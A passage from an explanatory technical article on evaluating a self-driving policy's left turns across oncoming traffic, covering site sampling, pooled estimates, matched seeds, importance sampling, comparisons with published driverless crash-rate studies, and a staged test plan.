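More runs at the same sites reduce only the second term. Suppose a policy fails 10% of turns on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between sites. Then v is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.1², or 0.08.

| Sites | Runs at each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 6.0 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 2.4 points |
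| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.7 points |

Doing ten times as many runs at three sites barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 300 runs over 30 sites cuts it by more than half. One run per site gives the most precise average, but the tester then can't tell whether a failure was due to the site or to chance. Five or ten runs per site seem a reasonable compromise.

The formula for clean runs also works for sites. If a policy handles every intersection in a random sample, the upper bound on the share of intersections it can't handle is 63% for 3 sites and 5% for 59. The sample must be drawn at random from the operational design domain, and the intersections in a ready-made simulator town don't meet that condition.

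The tester can calculate a confidence interval for a failure rate measured across many sites by resampling whole sites. With 20 sites, a program draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the failure rate from all their runs. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling single runs instead would make the interval too narrow.

### The same policy in two cities

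The exposure-weighted failure rate in a city is the sum of w_c · f_c over all cells, where w_c is the share of real left turns that fall in cell c and f_c is the failure rate there.

The next table shows policies A and B from the earlier four-policy example and adds a second constructed city, an old town with many skewed intersections and heavy traffic.

| Cell | A fails | B fails | Weight, first city | Weight, old town |
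|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angle, light | 2% | 8% | 60% | 20% |
| Right angle, heavy | 6% | 12% | 25% | 20% |
| Skewed, light | 20% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Skewed, heavy | 40% | 34% | 5% | 30% |

Policy A fails 6.7% of turns in the first city and 19.6% in the old town. Policy B fails 10.5% and 17.2%, so the better policy depends on the city. If the tester publishes the failure rate for every cell, an operator elsewhere can apply local weights without rerunning the test.

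If the failure rate is per turn, the weights have to be shares of turns. Shares of driving time would give heavy traffic too much weight because each turn takes longer there. By the earlier formula, the average wait is 3.2 seconds at 480 oncoming cars per hour and 8.8 seconds at 960. If crossing takes 4 seconds and each flow has the same number of turns, 64% of the time is spent in the heavier traffic.

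### The worst of many cells

A weighted total hardly changes when the failure rate in a rare cell changes. If policy A's failure rate at busy skewed intersections rose from 40% to 60%, its total in the first city would rise by only 1 percentage point. The failure rate at those intersections matters most to people who live near one, and it also matters to the operator, who could keep the vehicle away from them at rush hour, so it makes sense to report the worst cells next to the total.

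But the worst cell in a table looks worst partly because of bad luck. Suppose a policy fails exactly 10% of turns in each of 24 cells, and the tester runs each cell 20 times. By chance, some cells will show no failures and others five or six. On average, the worst cell will show a failure rate of about 25%, even though every cell is equally hard. The simplest remedy is to rerun the worst cells with new random seeds and report only the new runs.

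Partial pooling corrects the estimates without new runs. It moves each cell's estimate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the cell has fewer runs:

estimate = (failures + k · overall rate) / (runs + k)

The constant k has the same effect as adding k runs to each cell, with failures at the overall rate. With k = 20 and an overall failure rate of 10%, a cell with 5 failures in 20 runs gets an estimate of 17.5% instead of 25%. A cell with 50 failures in 200 runs gets 23.6%, because there is much more evidence that its failure rate is high.

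The right k depends on how much the cells' true rates differ. If those rates have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then k = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1, so k = 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The tester can estimate σ from how much more the observed rates vary than chance would explain. If chance explains all the variation, k becomes very large and every estimate moves to the overall rate, as it should in the example with 24 equal cells.

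Partial pooling can make a dangerous cell look safer than it is. A more refined version pulls the estimate for a busy skewed intersection towards those for other busy intersections and other skewed ones, but this partly assumes that the effects of layout and density simply add up, which the test is supposed to check. The published results should therefore include the raw counts as well, and a cell with a high raw rate deserves more runs even if its pooled estimate is moderate.

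### Matched seeds and adaptive allocation

A tester can compare two policies by running both with the same random seeds, so that each pair of runs starts with the same cars in the same positions. Suppose the first policy fails 20 of 200 turns, the second fails 12, and 10 of these turns are failed by both. The results then differ in 12 turns, 10 that only the first policy fails and 2 that only the second fails.

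With separate seeds, the difference of 4 percentage points would have a standard error of 2.7 points, so it could easily be chance. Matching the seeds reduces the standard error to 1.7 points, because turns that both policies fail or both complete no longer add noise. Among the turns that only one policy completes, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

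Matching works less well with reactive traffic, because the cars soon respond to what each policy does. Giving every simulated driver a separate stream of random numbers helps, because otherwise one extra decision by one car can change the numbers that all the others receive. Matched seeds don't make the estimate of either policy's failure rate more precise, and they don't replace testing at more sites.

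Adaptive allocation uses early results to decide where to spend the remaining runs. For the most precise weighted total, the number of runs in a cell should be proportional to

w_c · √(f_c(1 − f_c))

With 400 runs for policy A in the first city, this gives 162, 114, 77 and 47 runs in the four cells. The standard error falls only slightly, from 1.13 points with equal numbers of runs per cell to 1.04, so adaptive allocation is more useful for finding the worst cells. To find them, the tester gives more runs to cells whose upper bounds are still high and stops testing those that are clearly safe.

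If a cell has no failures in its first few runs, its estimated f is zero, and the formula would assign it no more runs. Using the pooled estimate instead avoids this. A tester who keeps adding runs to a cell until the result looks good will underestimate its failure rate, so the tester has to set the stopping rule before the runs start.

### Making rare collisions common

Even 300 runs per cell are far too few when collisions are as rare as they are on real roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers had 1.18 police-reported T-bone and angle crashes per million miles outside freeways in the four urban areas where the taxi operator Waymo ran driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. Even if all these crashes happened during left turns across oncoming traffic, and drivers made one such turn every 5 miles, there would be only 5.9 crashes per million turns.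 A tester would need about half a million runs without a collision to show that a policy is no worse than that.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations common in the test and then correcting for it. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Start from the natural distribution p(x) of scenarios, and choose a second distribution q(x) with more dangerous ones.
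2. Draw test scenarios x₁ to x_N from q.
3. Run the vehicle in each, and record I(x) = 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.
4. Convert the results back to a natural crash rate.

The conversion multiplies every crash by how much rarer its scenario is in natural traffic than in the test:

estimated crash rate = (1/N) · sum of I(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Suppose the oncoming driver speeds up just as the ego vehicle sets off in 1% of turns. The policy collides in 20% of those turns and in no others, so its true collision rate is 0.2%. A thousand ordinary runs would include about ten such drivers and two collisions, with a 14% chance of no collisions.

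The tester now makes half of the oncoming drivers speed up and gives each run with such a driver a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. About 500 of the 1,000 runs contain such a driver and about 100 end in a collision, so the estimate is 100 × 0.02/1,000, which is again 0.2%. The estimate is as precise as one from 55,000 ordinary runs.

The method can fail badly if the tester is wrong about which situations are dangerous. If 99% of the oncoming drivers speed up in the test, a run with an ordinary driver has a weight of 0.99/0.01, or 99. One unexpected collision with an ordinary driver would raise the estimated rate by 9.9 percentage points. If the tester leaves out ordinary drivers, such collisions can't occur in the test, and the estimate is too low with no sign of the error in the results.

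An early study of this approach, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), used recordings from the University of Michigan's Safety Pilot programme to model human drivers cutting in front of an automated vehicle. The researchers skewed the modelled behaviour towards risky cut-ins, then estimated how often conflicts, crashes and injuries would occur in normal driving. They report that this sped up evaluation by about 2,000 to 20,000 times. However, the automated vehicle was also a model, and the study covered only frontal collisions after unsafe cut-ins.

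A busy intersection is harder to test because many cars make many decisions, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all the decisions the tester has altered. If each of 100 decisions has a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1, the product can lie anywhere between 0.00003 and 14,000, so a few runs could dominate the result. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes a remedy, which is to change only the few variables critical to a crash and leave the rest at their natural distribution. Every unchanged variable then has a ratio of 1.

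*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses this idea in a driving test with simulated traffic at Mcity, a test site in Michigan. One vehicle becomes more adversarial by choosing its actions from a mixture of natural behaviour and behaviour that favours critical situations, while all the others behave naturally. Because the mixture always includes some natural behaviour, it never excludes anything real drivers do, and the ratio for a single decision can't become extremely large. If half the mixture is natural, for example, the ratio is at most 2.

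The correction recovers the collision rate only under p, the tester's model of natural traffic. If 3% of real drivers speed up instead of 1%, the policy's true collision rate in the example is 0.6%, but the test would still give 0.2%. The Mcity study reports validating its simulated traffic on crash rates and the mix of crash types. This makes the traffic more credible, but it doesn't show that a policy's simulated failure rate matches its rate on the road. A direct check would compare the two rates for the same policy in the same cells.

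### What crash records add

Public road data can't yet provide that comparison, but they show how one fleet's crashes compare with those of human drivers, including some crash types common at intersections.

In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (October 2025) divided crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types. Jang (2026) summarizes the results in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and reports that the largest reduction was in intersection crashes between vehicles. Waymo's own researchers did the 2025 study, so independent studies are a useful check.

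Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared driverless and human crash rates in a July 2026 preprint, which they have submitted to a journal. They read the crash reports that US companies must file and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. This step is subjective, but without it the many trivial bumps in the companies' reports would make the fleet look much worse. They found 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

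| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.03 |

The overall reduction of 68% compares fleets that split their miles differently among cities. San Francisco accounts for 32% of Waymo's miles but 12% of the human miles. Weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's miles in each city gives 3.84 crashes per million miles and a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities makes almost no difference.

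Austin has the highest estimated crash rate of any cell, at 3.6 per million miles, but the estimate is based on only two crashes. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, or from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Partial pooling, with k equivalent to 2 million miles at the overall Waymo rate, would lower the estimate to 1.8.

The difference between Phoenix and San Francisco is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. San Francisco's denser traffic could explain it, but other explanations are just as plausible. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California. The human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. If crashes are less frequent in those areas, including them makes the human rate too low for a fair comparison.

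Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of T-bone and angle crashes was 0.39 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.59). These include crashes during left turns across oncoming traffic and crashes in which another driver runs a red light. They considered the Waymo car the primary contributor, or possibly so, in only 10 of all 64 crashes. A crash rate therefore depends partly on how other people drive and isn't the policy's failure rate.

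Jang comes closer to measuring left-turn crashes. The study uses no mileage data and compares only the mix of crash types, so it can include every company that files reports. The share of crashes in which either vehicle turned across the other's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Multiplying this by the overall rate ratio of 0.32 would put the driverless rate of such crashes at roughly 7 to 15% of the human rate. The calculation is crude because the two studies cover different companies and use different human data.

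Jang had a language model sort the written reports into crash types. Its labels matched the structured data in 74% of the cases that could be checked, but none of these were turn-across-path crashes. Labeling errors could explain the whole difference only if the model missed more than half of the turn-across-path crashes, assuming it never mislabeled other crashes as this type. A second check, which used the recorded turning movements instead of the model's labels, supported the finding in most comparisons but not when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the fleets' driving conditions.

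Jang reports an older, contrary result from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which found that accidents while turning were 1.98 times as likely for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones. Its data mix driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, so the finding may not apply to driverless fleets. Neither study has data on how many turns the vehicles made. A fleet whose routes avoid unprotected left turns would have few crashes in them even if it handled them badly.

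None of these studies gives a crash rate by number of legs, exit angle or traffic density. Teoh and colleagues couldn't even calculate rates by speed limit or lighting, because there were no mileage figures for either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. That many miles would narrow the intervals, but calculating rates by layout and density would still require dividing the miles the same way. Operators could publish this breakdown, since they know where each car drove and could estimate the traffic around it.

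The records also come mostly from streets that the fleet drives every day. The fleet's first months in a new city are closer to a test at unseen intersections. In San Francisco, Waymo had 6 crashes in 2.5 million miles in 2023 and 19 in 13.5 million miles in 2024. The rate fell from 2.44 to 1.41 crashes per million miles, which could be due to chance or newer software.

In Jang's data, the driverless car was stationary at impact in 42% of crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, compared with 5% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Simulated drivers who brake instantly would rarely hit a stationary car, so tests that use them could miss many of these crashes.

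### A test plan for the left turn

This plan tests one trained policy on the left turn across oncoming traffic. It covers the 24 cells suggested earlier instead of all 972.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Layout | exit at 90° or 60°; one, two or three oncoming lanes |
| Density | 5, 10, 20 or 40 oncoming vehicles per kilometre, counted over all lanes together |
| Held constant | green light without an arrow, weather, mix of cautious and assertive drivers |
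| Unseen sites | 20 intersections drawn at random from the operational design domain, each built in all six layouts, with no version in the training data |
| First stage | 5 runs per site in every cell: 2,400 runs |
| Baseline | 5 runs per density at each of 20 training sites: 400 runs |
| Second stage | the six cells with the highest pooled failure rates, with 20 runs at each of 20 further unseen sites: 2,400 runs |
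| Third stage | importance sampling, with more oncoming drivers who speed up: 1,200 runs |
| Weights | share of left turns in each cell, for every city where the vehicle will drive |

The total is 6,400 runs, about 2% of the number needed to run all 972 cells 300 times each. At 30 seconds each, they take 53 hours on one machine. Density is counted over all lanes together, so adding a lane doesn't add traffic. Every site has every layout, so the 90° and 60° intersections being compared are in the same neighbourhoods. These versions of the sites are artificial, however, so some of the sites added in the second stage should be real skewed intersections.

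The other cars need to react to the ego vehicle after about a second, as a human driver would. The tester should repeat each failed turn with a competent reference driver and, if possible, rerun a sample of all turns with a second traffic model. A second policy would run on the same sites and seeds. To compare training methods, the tester needs several separately trained policies for each method.

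For each cell, the tester should publish:

- the number of sites, runs, failures and collisions, and the ego vehicle's speed at each impact
- the number of runs in which an oncoming car actually required a response, and the failures in those runs
- the number of failed turns that the reference driver completed
- the failure rate at each site, so that readers can see whether a few sites account for most failures

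The summary should then give the weighted failure rate for each city, with an interval from resampling sites, and the failure rates in the six worst cells, calculated from the second stage alone. It should also give the difference in failure rate between training and unseen sites, using the same layouts and densities for both.

A cell with no failures in the first stage has 100 runs but only 20 sites. If all sites were equally hard, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3%, but the policy could fail every turn at up to 14% of intersections of that kind. If that is too many for the intended use, the tester should add sites to the cell before adding runs.
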